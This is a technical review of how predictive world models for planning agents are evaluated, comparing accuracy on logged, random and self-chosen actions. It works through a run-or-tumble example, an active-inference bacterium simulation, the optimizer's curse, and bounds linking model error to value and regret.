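# Testing predictive models on an agent's own actions rather than on passive data

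## Predictive models, actions and three kinds of test data

A predictive model, also called a world model, takes a situation and a candidate action and predicts what follows. Agents that plan depend on such models. A robot choosing how to grip a cup needs to predict how each grip would turn out, and a program deciding whether to send a patient a reminder now or in the evening needs to predict the effect of each choice. Researchers can test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but what happened depends on the actions taken. A model can therefore be accurate on data the agent did not produce and inaccurate on the actions the agent goes on to choose, or the reverse.

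The problem arises in control engineering, robotics, computational biology and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards). The vocabulary differs between fields, and a few words, including "passive" and "closed-loop", have several meanings.

### Models, policies and planners

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the term *world model*. In the narrow sense, a world model takes actions as input and predicts what would happen if the agent took them. In the broad sense, it is any system that predicts or generates future states, including a video generator that continues a clip without any action as input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) expresses the difference in conditional probabilities. An action-conditioned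 model gives p(next observation | history, action), while an unconditioned model gives only p(next observation | history). The unconditioned model averages over whatever actions people or machines took in its training data, so an agent can't use it to compare one action with another.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the agent's history to a probability distribution over actions, so the rule may involve chance, and a rule that always picks the same action for a given history is a special case. An agent can learn a policy directly, for instance by copying human demonstrations, without an explicit predictive model. Or it can use a planner, a procedure that searches a model's predictions for the action with the best predicted result. In one common scheme, model predictive control, the planner considers many sequences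 of actions, uses the model to predict where each one ends, and keeps the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. The agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

A planner and a model together form a policy, since they return an action for any situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, calls this an implicit policy. Replacing the model may therefore change what the agent does, even if the planner stays the same.

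### Error is an average over a test distribution

To score a model, a tester takes some situations and actions, obtains the model's prediction for each, and applies a loss, a number that grows with the distance between prediction and truth. The model's error is the average loss:

$$\text{error}(M; d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d}\left[\text{loss}(M(s,a), \text{truth})\right]$$

Here M is the model, s is a situation, a is an action, and d is the distribution that sets how often each situation-action pair appears in the test. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an average of this form for models used to control a physical system, such as a helicopter. Their loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. The resulting average depends on both M and d, and three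 choices of d matter most.

One choice is logged data, which consists of stored records of what other people or agents did and what followed. Robot demonstrations by a skilled operator are a typical example. Logged-data accuracy is a model's accuracy on such records. According to *AnyGoal* (2026), these records reflect the actions the recorded policy took in each situation, not arbitrary actions. A careful driver's logs, for example, contain almost no information about what happens after a sharp turn into a wall.

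A tester can also draw the actions at random, which gives random-action accuracy. This covers every action, including many that no competent agent would take. The tester still has to decide where the situations come from. Ross and Bagnell note that sampling evenly over situations as well as actions often requires a system that the tester can set to any state. That is easy in a simulator but harder with a real helicopter.

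Alternatively, the agent that uses the model can choose the actions, and the tester scores the model on what follows. This is own-action accuracy, the only one of these measures whose test data depend on the model under test. Logs and random actions stay the same whichever model is scored. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured error this way across 31 simulated tasks in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. At regular intervals during training, they ran each agent for four episodes and averaged its model's loss along the path the agent took. They note that different agents therefore visit different distributions of states, so two agents' scores come from different test data.

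The literature uses "passive" for both logged data and random actions. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) defines active accuracy as accuracy on self-chosen actions and passive accuracy as accuracy on random ones. Chen and colleagues' "passive agent" learns entirely from another agent's stored experience, so the word describes the training data rather than the test. Their design builds on *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Zhu also uses "passive" for video and other observations that come without any record of actions. In all these uses, the agent using the model did not choose the actions, and "passive data" is a reasonable umbrella term for test data of that sort.

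### An example: run or tumble

A swimming bacterium can either run, which takes it straight ahead, or tumble, which leaves it facing in a new random direction. In an invented example, running succeeds with probability 0.9 and tumbling with probability 0.5. Three agents face this situation, each with its own model, and each takes the action its model predicts is more likely to succeed. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. The logs come from another agent that tumbled 90% of the time.

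| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for running (truth 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prediction for tumbling (truth 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error on random actions | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Error on logged data | 0.144 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Action the agent takes | run | run | tumble |
| Error on own actions | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Model A predicts running with no error and tumbling with a squared error of 0.16. Random actions are split equally between the two, so the model's average error on them is 0.08. Tumbling makes up 90% of the actions in the logs, so its average error there is 0.144. An agent using model A never tumbles, so the model's error on the agent's own actions is zero.

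The ranking of the models changes with the test distribution. On random actions, B ranks first, then A, then C. On the logs, B is also first, but C ranks ahead of A because the logs rarely test the prediction that C gets badly wrong. On the agent's own actions, A and C tie for first and B is last. None of these rankings is due to an arithmetic mistake or sampling error, so any claim about which model is most accurate has to specify the actions.

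A predictor that ignores the action can still score well on logged data. Its best forecast on these logs is their average success rate, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, for both moves. Its error on the logs is then 0.0144, a tenth of model A's, but a planner using it could only choose between the moves at random. *AnyGoal* describes this as a real danger in training, because a model that learns only from logs with little variety of action may degenerate into predicting what usually happens next.

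Model C has zero own-action error, yet its decisions are the worst of the three. Its agent tumbles, and the model correctly predicts a success rate of 0.5. The test doesn't check the model's false prediction of 0.3 for running, which led the agent to rule it out. An own-action test scores only the action the agent took, but whether that action was a good choice depends on the alternatives. Model B, by contrast, is off by 0.2 on the action its agent takes, but the agent does as well as possible because 0.7 still exceeds 0.5.

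In larger systems too, a model with small prediction errors can lead to poor decisions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a world model called LeWorldModel, compared three saved versions of the model by planning with each on identical episodes. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error on held-out data was the worst of the three at planning for distant goals. The cause is uncertain, because the versions also differed in how much history they took as input, and three versions are too few to tell whether that difference was responsible. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped across 256 planning runs in each of four settings.

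The table compares predictions with true probabilities, but a real tester sees only outcomes. If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, even a perfect prediction p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for running and 0.25 for tumbling. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) explains, for a related loss, that a perfect model of a random world still has a loss above zero, and that one would like to reduce the excess over that minimum.

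On logs or random actions, the floor is the same for A, B and C, so it doesn't affect their ranking. On each model's own actions, the floor differs, and the errors become 0.09 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.25 for C. C falls from joint first to last merely because the result of a tumble is harder to predict. C does belong last, but the test ranks it there by luck. Suppose tumbling succeeded 5% of the time, and C predicted exactly that while giving running a 3% chance of success. Its own-action error on raw outcomes would then be about 0.05, the lowest of the three, though its decisions would be even worse than before. Tschantz and colleagues could avoid this problem in simulation by comparing each prediction with that of a reference model trained on unlimited data.

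### Value, regret and tests that close the loop

If accuracy on every one of these distributions can mislead, the obvious thing to look at is how well the agent does. Reinforcement learning expresses this through a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and that is higher for better results. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

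$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where π is the policy, R the reward and T the last step. For tasks without a fixed end it is usual to multiply each later reward by a further factor γ, slightly below 1. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give a helpful reading of this discount: at every step the task continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps. Running or tumbling is a single step. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is simply the success rate.

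Regret is the value an agent loses by acting on a model instead of choosing the best available action. The best action in the example is worth 0.9. The agents with models A and B have no regret, and the agent with model C has a regret of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Ross and Bagnell use costs instead of rewards and measure the difference from any rival policy. Their definition is often more practical because, outside a worked example, the tester seldom knows what the best action would have achieved.

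An agent with model C could discover its mistake in a few runs through exploration, which means taking actions to learn their effects rather than for their expected reward. But model C predicts that each run would lower expected success by 0.2, when it would actually raise it by 0.4, so a planner that only maximises predicted reward will never choose one. Exploration can also have real drawbacks. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that learn when to offer health advice, where a few badly timed messages may lead the user to delete the app, which ends the learning.

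Measuring value or regret requires a closed-loop test, in which the agent acts on the model's predictions and experiences the results. An open-loop test only compares predictions with stored outcomes. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* Of the 160 robotics benchmarks they catalogued, 113 score success in a closed loop and 43 score the quality of predictions in an open loop. Most of the closed-loop benchmarks accept any policy, whether or not it uses a predictive model. Only four of the 160 turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result. Yu and colleagues use "closed-loop" somewhat differently, for a test in which the model runs on its own earlier predictions instead of real observations. That test doesn't require an agent to act in the real world.

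A single closed-loop run can measure both own-action accuracy and value if someone records the model's prediction before each action. The two measurements are still separate. For example, the agent with model C would have a perfectly calibrated forecast but a success rate 0.4 below what was possible.

The first question is when accuracy on passive data is a guide to accuracy on the actions an agent will choose for itself, and how each measure goes wrong when it is not. The second is whether to judge a model by its accuracy at all or by the goals and decisions it supports, and if by those, which ones. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, hold that for robots predictive quality matters only as far as it is useful for action. By that standard, model A is faultless as long as the agent is free to run, because its error of 0.4 in predicting tumbling does no harm.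 But if something blocks the way ahead, and the only alternative to tumbling is a move that succeeds 30% of the time, an agent with an accurate forecast for that move and model A's forecast for tumbling will make the wrong choice.

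## The simulated bacterium: an experiment that measured both accuracies

The two moves in the run-or-tumble example come from a computer simulation by Tschantz and colleagues. They scored the same models on the agents' own actions and on random ones, and also tested how well each model helped the agent reach its goal. They asked how an organism with limited resources might learn an action-oriented model, one meant to support useful behaviour rather than to describe the world completely or even accurately. It could learn while pursuing a goal, so that its data come mostly from situations that matter for that goal. But an agent that starts with a poor model will act on it, and the data it collects may never correct the model, a cycle they call a bad bootstrap.

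### The task and the table

The simulated bacterium lives in a space with a chemical source. At each step it observes a positive gradient if it is facing towards the source or a negative gradient if it is facing away. It then either runs one unit forward or tumbles. Running in positive gradients and tumbling in negative ones will bring it to the source, which biologists call chemotaxis. Tschantz and colleagues chose this as a simple test case, not as a realistic model of biology.

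The predictive model is a small table. For each combination of current gradient and action, it gives the probability that the next gradient will be positive or negative. There are four combinations, and the two probabilities in each must sum to one, so the agent has only four numbers to learn. The table has no entries for the bacterium's position or the location of the source. Each agent started with random values and adjusted them slightly after every step. It also tracked how uncertain each value was, and some of the agents used this uncertainty to choose their actions.

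### Four ways of choosing actions

The agents follow active inference, a theory of perception, learning and action in which an agent's goals take the form of expectations. The bacterium's model assigns a high prior probability to positive gradients, and the agent acts to make its observations fit. It compares actions by their expected free energy, G, where lower is better. With the sign reversed, this is a sum of two terms:

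$$-G(a) = I(a) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o) \mid a\right]$$

I(a) is the information the agent expects to gain about its table by taking action a. In the second term, the goal term, P(o) is the prior probability of an observation, so the term is higher for actions that the agent expects to lead to the observations it prefers. The weight δ sets the balance between the two terms, and Tschantz and colleagues fixed it at 1/10 to keep them in the same range.

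Suppose, for example, that P gives positive gradients a probability of 0.9. If the agent expects an action to lead to a positive gradient 80% of the time, the action's expected log probability is −0.54. For a 50% action, it is −1.20. The difference, multiplied by 1/10, is about 0.07, so the agent will prefer the 50% action if it expects to learn at least 0.07 nats more from it (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

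During learning, one group of agents used the whole sum, a second only the goal term, and a third only the information term. A fourth group acted at random. All of them looked just one step ahead.

Learning then stopped, and each agent restarted at a random point 400 units from the source, with 1,000 steps to approach it. In this test every agent used the combined rule, since an agent that seeks only information, or acts at random, has no reason to approach the source. Any difference in the final distance therefore came from the learned tables. Each result is an average over 300 models that learned under the same rule for the same length of time.

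Models from the combined learners did best, consistently bringing the bacterium close to the source after fewer learning steps than any other group's models needed. Models from the information-only and random learners also improved with more learning. Models from the goal-only learners did barely better than untrained models, however long the learning lasted.

### What each group learned

Tschantz and colleagues measured overall accuracy as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each table and a "true" model, which had unlimited training on every combination of gradient and action. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The information-only and random learners had the most accurate tables, and the goal-only learners had the least accurate. The combined learners' tables worked best, but they were significantly less accurate than those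 of the information-only and random learners.

Learners that acted at random learned as much as those that deliberately sought information, because there were so few possible transitions that random behaviour soon covered nearly all of them. In a further experiment with many more states, the information-only learners ended up with considerably more accurate models than the random ones.

The groups differed in accuracy because they had gathered different data. Over 1,000 learning steps, the information-only and random agents sampled the possible transitions fairly evenly, while the goal-only and combined agents mostly sampled one, running in a positive gradient and staying in it. The researchers measured how far each part of an agent's table had moved from its random starting values, which isn't quite the same as how much more accurate it had become. For three of the four combinations, the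 goal-only and combined agents' tables had changed substantially less than the other agents' tables. For the fourth, running in a positive gradient, the goal-only agents' tables had changed as much as the information-only and random agents' tables, and the combined agents' tables had changed substantially more.

A control experiment reversed the preference, so that agents sought negative gradients. The goal-only and combined learners now mostly ran down the gradient and learned most about doing that. Their goal therefore determined which part of the table they learned, rather than some feature of the environment that made one part easier. The other two groups' models did not depend on the preference.

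After 300 steps of learning, each agent acted for another 1,000 steps, choosing actions by the same rule as before. At every step, Tschantz and colleagues compared its model's prediction with the true model's, either for the action the agent had chosen (the own-action test) or for a random one (the random-action test), and summed the squared errors. The goal-only learners had the lowest error on their own actions, followed by the combined learners. The information-only learners had the highest, because they kept seeking out the transitions they knew least about. The two tests gave the same result for the random learners.

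Finally, the researchers measured the models' simplicity. After 500 steps of learning and 500 more of acting, they removed each parameter in turn and checked whether the data then supported the model better. The combined learners had the most parameters whose removal increased this support, followed by the goal-only learners. For the goal-only learners, these were mostly the parameters for running in negative gradients and tumbling in positive ones, which chemotaxis doesn't require.

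### Bad bootstraps

To find out whether the goal-only learners only needed more time, Tschantz and colleagues let agents learn for 4,000 steps and then tested them for 1,000. Under their lenient criterion, an agent passed if it ended the test more than 50 units closer to the source. Every model from the other three groups passed, but 36% of the goal-only models failed. Extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference.

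They examined one failed model, chosen at random. Its agent tumbled continually, even when facing the source, because the table wrongly listed tumbling as more likely than running to lead to a positive gradient. Since the agent never ran, it never collected the data that would have corrected the table. Model C in the earlier example has the same flaw.

This explanation depends on how the agents choose their actions. In the main text, each agent takes the action it rates as more likely, but in the pseudocode it picks an action at random, using those ratings as probabilities. An agent that picked at random would sometimes run by chance and could discover its mistake, so continual tumbling fits the main text's description better.

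The other 64% of goal-only models did at least some chemotaxis, yet the group's average was hardly better than that of untrained models. Some untrained models can already perform the task because their random starting values happen to favour the right moves. Goal-only learning therefore seems to have mostly preserved whatever advantage or disadvantage a model started with.

The researchers also gave one of these faulty tables to an agent that kept learning under the combined rule. At first it tumbled, because its table still favoured tumbling. As it became more certain about the effects of tumbling, the information term for that action shrank, while the term for running stayed the same. After about 900 steps, running had the higher total. The agent ran, found that running kept it in a positive gradient, and continued. It made this switch without ever fully resolving its uncertainty about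 tumbling.

### High accuracy on own actions, little use for the task

Tschantz and colleagues point out that the goal-only learners had the least accurate models overall but predicted the results of their own actions best. They give much less attention to how this compares with task performance.

| Rule during learning | Closeness to the true model | Accuracy on own actions | Reaching the source |
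|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | lowest | highest | barely better than untrained |
| Combined | third | second | best, after the fewest steps |
| Random | joint highest | third | improved with learning |
| Information only | joint highest | lowest | improved with learning |

Choosing among these groups by own-action accuracy would have selected the only one that hardly learned the task. Closeness to the true model would have been a safer guide because it ranks the goal-only learners last, but it would have missed the best group.

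Each agent is tested on the data its own actions produce, so the test is easier for an agent that repeats one familiar action than for one that looks for surprises. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a related result for agents that choose between simplified descriptions of the world. If an agent scores each description by how well it predicts that description's own categories, it can settle on one that groups together situations that call for different actions, and its own data will never give it evidence against that choice.

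The table has two limitations. Its two columns describe different behaviour, because each agent acted under its own learning rule in the accuracy test but under the combined rule in the task test. The own-action errors are also averages over all 300 agents in a group, so they don't show whether the stuck agents had lower errors than the successful ones.

The errors also measure distance from an ideal model, which is available only in a simulation. The passive condition used random actions, so the experiment provides no evidence about logged data.

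### Does inaccuracy help?

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their models supported adaptive behaviour "because of" their inaccuracy, not just in spite of it. The combined learners did master the task in fewer steps than the others, with less accurate tables than the information-only and random learners. But the claim that the inaccuracy itself helped is much stronger than that result.

Their argument for it rests mainly on how active inference represents goals, with the agent's preference for positive gradients encoded as a belief that such gradients are likely. This belief is objectively false, but the agent makes it come true by acting on it, so in that sense a false belief produces the useful behaviour. This seems to be a result of the notation rather than a finding. A reinforcement learning agent could store the same preference as a reward, separate from its predictions, and behave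 the same way without the false belief. The experiment can't support the argument either, because every agent had the preference during the task test.

The errors in the learned table, by contrast, seem unlikely to have helped. In the true table, running in a positive gradient nearly always keeps the bacterium in a positive gradient, while tumbling leaves it facing the source about half the time. An agent that uses the true table and takes the action with the best predicted result will therefore run in positive gradients and tumble in negative ones. No policy does better with two observations and two actions, so errors in the table could not improve on it.

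A simpler explanation is that the combined learners used their limited experience to learn what mattered most. They learned more than the other learners about running in a positive gradient and less about the rest, and the inaccuracy was a by-product. One could test this by correcting the neglected entries in a combined learner's table and running the agent again. If inaccuracy itself helps, the corrected agent should do worse. The experiment did not include this comparison.

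Tschantz and colleagues also suggest that a simpler model uses less of an organism's energy and is quicker to use. That would be an advantage, but the simulation did not penalise the bacterium for having more parameters. The advantage would also come from leaving things out, which is different from getting them wrong. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, leave things out deliberately. Their method builds a model of a small arcade game from scratch and keeps only the transitions that belong to closed routes through goal states. A specialised model may do badly if the goal changes, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive one might then learn the new task more easily.

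### Larger tasks

The bacterium's world has only four numbers to learn, and attempts to use the combined rule in larger worlds have had mixed results. *Scaling active inference* (2019), which appeared shortly before the bacterium study, reports an encouraging result. It compares agents on MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill. After 100 rounds of training, the agent using the combined rule had visited more of the possible states than an agent that sought only reward, or one that sought reward and added random noise to its actions. Wider coverage should help a model become accurate, but it is not a measure of accuracy.

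In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite of the bacterium result. Their agents received images and had four actions. Agents that sought only reward solved the task under two of three methods of selecting actions, but no agent with an information term solved it under any. The standard combined agent evidently kept choosing "down" and became, in their words, "an expert" at predicting what followed. Again, the model predicted the results of the agent's habitual action well but was of little use, though here the combined rule produced it.

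The likely reason is that this information term worked differently. It favoured actions whose outcomes stayed close to the model's predictions, so an agent could satisfy it by repeating actions whose outcomes it already predicted well. The bacterium's term favoured actions that would change the table, so it favoured an action less once that action was familiar. But Champion and colleagues also tried three other versions of their term, which failed too, and they regard the right formulation as an open question.

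Model accuracy also did not track success on the task in this experiment. A model trained on random actions learned the dynamics of the environment very well, while the successful reward-only agent had a poor model of them. This is limited evidence about the value of accurate models, because the agent with the good model kept acting at random and never used it to plan, and the reward-only agent chose its actions with a separate network that estimated future reward directly.

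*AXIOM* (2025), on which Tschantz also worked, describes an agent that learns simple video games in 10,000 steps. In eight of ten games, its average total reward was higher without the information term. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but in Drive the score was −32 without the term and −49 with it, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. The paper's explanation is that the term draws the agent to informative situations that carry penalties. These totals include the reward lost while learning, whereas the bacterium's test began only after learning had ended, so any reward lost while exploring did not count.

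Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curiosity is Knowledge* that, under certain assumptions, the combined rule leads an agent to correct beliefs and limits its total regret if the weight on information is large enough at every step. The required weight is the smallest ratio, across the available actions, of the expected penalty to the expected information gain. It can rise as the agent has less left to learn, so a weight that was sufficient early on may later be too small.

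Kandemir and Çelikok proved that a fixed weight can fail. After n tries of an action, the expected information gain has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the typical error in the action's estimated value has fallen only in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 cuts the information gain by a factor of 100 and the error by a factor of 10, so the incentive to explore can fade while the agent is still wrong about which action is best.

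For any fixed weight, there is an environment with four states and two actions in which an agent that always takes the top-rated action has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action. Drawing actions at random according to their ratings avoids this, but the agent then keeps choosing worse actions at a steady rate. Using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain solves the problem. The bacterium experiment used a fixed weight, so none of the combined learners may have stayed stuck partly because the bacterium's two actions are easy to tell apart.

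## Why a model's error changes when a planner uses it

The goal-only bacteria predicted the results of their own actions better than any other group because they had trained on little else. Training on an agent's own actions lowers own-action error, since a model usually predicts better where it has more data. Planning with a fixed model tends to raise this error. A planner searches for actions with high predictions, and some predictions are high only because the model overrates the action. The planner's choices can also take the agent into situations that the training data did not cover. If an agent alternates between acting and retraining, its own-action error depends on how quickly new data correct the mistakes that planning exposes.

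### Choosing the highest prediction favours overrated actions

Suppose an agent has ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent picks actions at random, the average error is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. If a planner uses the same model to pick the action with the highest prediction, the agent expects about 1.54 on average but receives 0, and the mean squared error rises to about 2.7.

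Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures. The average overrating is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. It rises more and more slowly as options are added, reaching about 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

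Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value. Let ṽ be a prediction and v a true value, and assume that each prediction is right on average. Call the option with the highest prediction i* and the truly best option i′. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than i′, and the second because no option has a higher prediction than i*. The right-hand side averages zero, so the average overrating of the chosen option is at least zero.

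The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because the planner then usually picks it regardless of the errors. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced their original numbers for this case because the simulation was faulty, but the direction of the effect didn't change. Correlated errors also reduce the effect. For example, two equally good options might each have a prediction that is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one prediction is too high 75% of the time, and the planner then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen prediction is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, if a robot's model misjudges the battery level and therefore misjudges every action equally, its forecasts are wrong but the error doesn't favour any action.

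Overrating an action is different from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best action. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the overrating itself.) The agent with ten worthless actions loses nothing by its choice, since every alternative is also worth 0. Overrating causes a loss when it displaces a better action. If there is an eleventh action that is worth 1 and that the model predicts perfectly, the planner will still pass it over whenever any of the other ten errors exceeds 1. This happens 82% of the time, so the average regret is 0.82. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing the best treatment in a randomised experiment, treats overrating and regret as separate targets and shows that the best correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker.

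Smith and Winkler propose combining each prediction with a prior estimate, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A prediction of 2 with an error variance of 3 then shrinks to 0.5, while a prediction of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.0, so the planner should prefer the action with the lower but more reliable prediction. If the variances are right, this removes the overrating on average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. For a predictive model in an unfamiliar situation, the error variance may be as hard to estimate as the outcome.

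### From one-step errors to an error in value

When an agent plans over many steps, the model errors that matter depend on where the agent goes. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) expresses this with an exact identity that compares the value a model predicts for a policy π with the value π actually achieves. In this comparison, the model and the real world have the same rewards and starting situations, and differ only in what follows each action.

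The derivation uses a series of imaginary mixed runs. Let W_j be the expected total reward when the real world determines what follows the first j actions and the model determines everything after that. W_0 is then the value in the model, and W_j approaches the true value as j grows. The whole gap is therefore a sum of small ones:

$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\left(W_j - W_{j+1}\right)$$

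Two neighbouring runs differ in a single transition. Both reach situation s_j and action a_j through the real world, with the same rewards on the way. In W_j the next situation s′ comes from the model, and in W_{j+1} it comes from the real world. Both runs then continue inside the model, where s′ is worth V_model(s′). The effect of that single transition is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}\left[V_{\text{model}}(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{true}}\left[V_{\text{model}}(s')\right]$$

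The next situation lies j + 1 steps from the start, so the discount gives

$$W_j - W_{j+1} = \gamma^{\,j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where the average is over real-world runs of π. The weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1 − γ). Taking that total out of the sum leaves a weighted average, in which early steps count more:

$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}\left[G(s,a)\right]$$

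Here d_π is the distribution of situations and actions that π visits in the real world, with step j weighted by (1 − γ)γ^j.

For example, a walking robot earns 1 for every step it begins upright and nothing once it has fallen, and γ is 0.99. The model predicts that the robot never falls, so the predicted value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot actually has a 1% chance of falling at each step, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. While the robot is upright, the model's predicted next situation is worth 100, but the real next situation is worth 99 on average by the model's own values, so G is 1. After a fall, G is 0. The robot is upright for 50.25% of the weighted time, and γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the identity gives 99 × 0.5025 × 1 = 49.75, which is the difference between the predicted and true values. An error of one percentage point in a single-step prediction therefore makes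 the predicted value about twice the true value.

The average is over what the current policy π does in the real world, so data from π's own actions are the right test of its predicted value. Data from random actions or another agent's logs would include errors that never arise under π and might miss errors that arise constantly. In the identity, a prediction error matters only through its effect on value, so squared error is still an imperfect measure.

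A tester who knows only how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones can still use the identity to get an upper limit on the gap. *MoMA* (2024) shows that if values lie between −C and C, the gap is at most 2Cγ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the robot, this limit is 99.5, twice the actual gap.

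*MOPO* (2020) proves a version of the identity with the model and the real world swapped. It averages over the situations that π visits inside the model, and it uses the true values of the next situations instead of the model's values. For the robot, which never falls in the model, this gives 99 × (50.25 − 49.75), again about 49.75. This version requires no new runs in the real world, but it contains true values that nobody knows. *MOPO* therefore subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses the same identity to derive a lower limit on a policy's real value. The policy is for taking patients off heart-support devices, where trying out a new one could be dangerous.

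### Why own-action data do not cover a better policy

The identity holds for every policy, but each policy has its own distribution of visits. Suppose the robot's model now has the right probability of falling with its usual gait, so its own-action error is zero and it correctly predicts a value of 50.25. The robot would never fall with a second gait, but the model gives that gait a 3% chance of falling at each step and so predicts a value of only 25.2. The planner therefore keeps the usual gait, and the agent loses 49.75 in value. Data from the usual gait contain no information about this mistake.

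For any rival policy π′, the loss from following π instead has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned} V_{\text{true}}(\pi') - V_{\text{true}}(\pi) = {} & \left[V_{\text{true}}(\pi') - V_{\text{model}}(\pi')\right] \\ & + \left[V_{\text{model}}(\pi') - V_{\text{model}}(\pi)\right] \\ & + \left[V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right] \end{aligned}$$

The first line is how much the model underestimates the value of the rival policy, and it depends on the model's errors along the rival's path. The middle line is zero or less if the planner has found the policy with the highest predicted value. The last line is how much the model overestimates the value of the agent's own policy, and data from the agent's own actions can measure it.

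*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a limit on regret for plans in organisations that also applies here. If the predicted value of every available plan is within ε of the truth, and the search finds a plan within δ of the highest prediction, regret is at most 2ε + δ. One ε allows for underrating the best plan and the other for overrating the chosen one. A faster search can reduce δ but not ε. An average error on validation data can't be used as ε, because ε has to hold for every plan, including plans nobody has tried.

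Data from one policy do say something about policies close to it. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that uses data from a fixed reference policy and adds a term that grows as the new policy moves away. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a similar result:

$$\left|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{model}}} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\right)$$

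R_max is the largest possible reward, ε_model bounds the model's average error on the data, and ε_π bounds how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Both the error and the departure are measured as Kullback-Leibler divergences. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping ε_π small conflicts with the usual aim of improving quickly on the old policy.

The limit is also very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 14,000, while two values can never differ by more than 200. Even if the model is perfect on the data, the guarantee is uninformative unless ε_π is below roughly 0.00005. Results in practice can be much better than the guarantee implies. Luo and colleagues dropped the constraint on how far the policy could move, and their algorithm still learned simulated movement tasks well. After a million real steps, it matched or beat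 a model-free method that had used eight million. But it collected fresh data with each new policy, so the model never had to extrapolate from one old dataset for long.

### Mixing the agent's own data with exploration

Ross and Bagnell analysed what an agent gains by collecting data this way. Their baseline, which they call Batch, gathers all its data from one exploration distribution, fits a model and plans once. The upper bound on its regret includes the model's average training error multiplied by a factor that measures how poorly the data match the policies. For each policy, the mismatch is the largest ratio, across all situation-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

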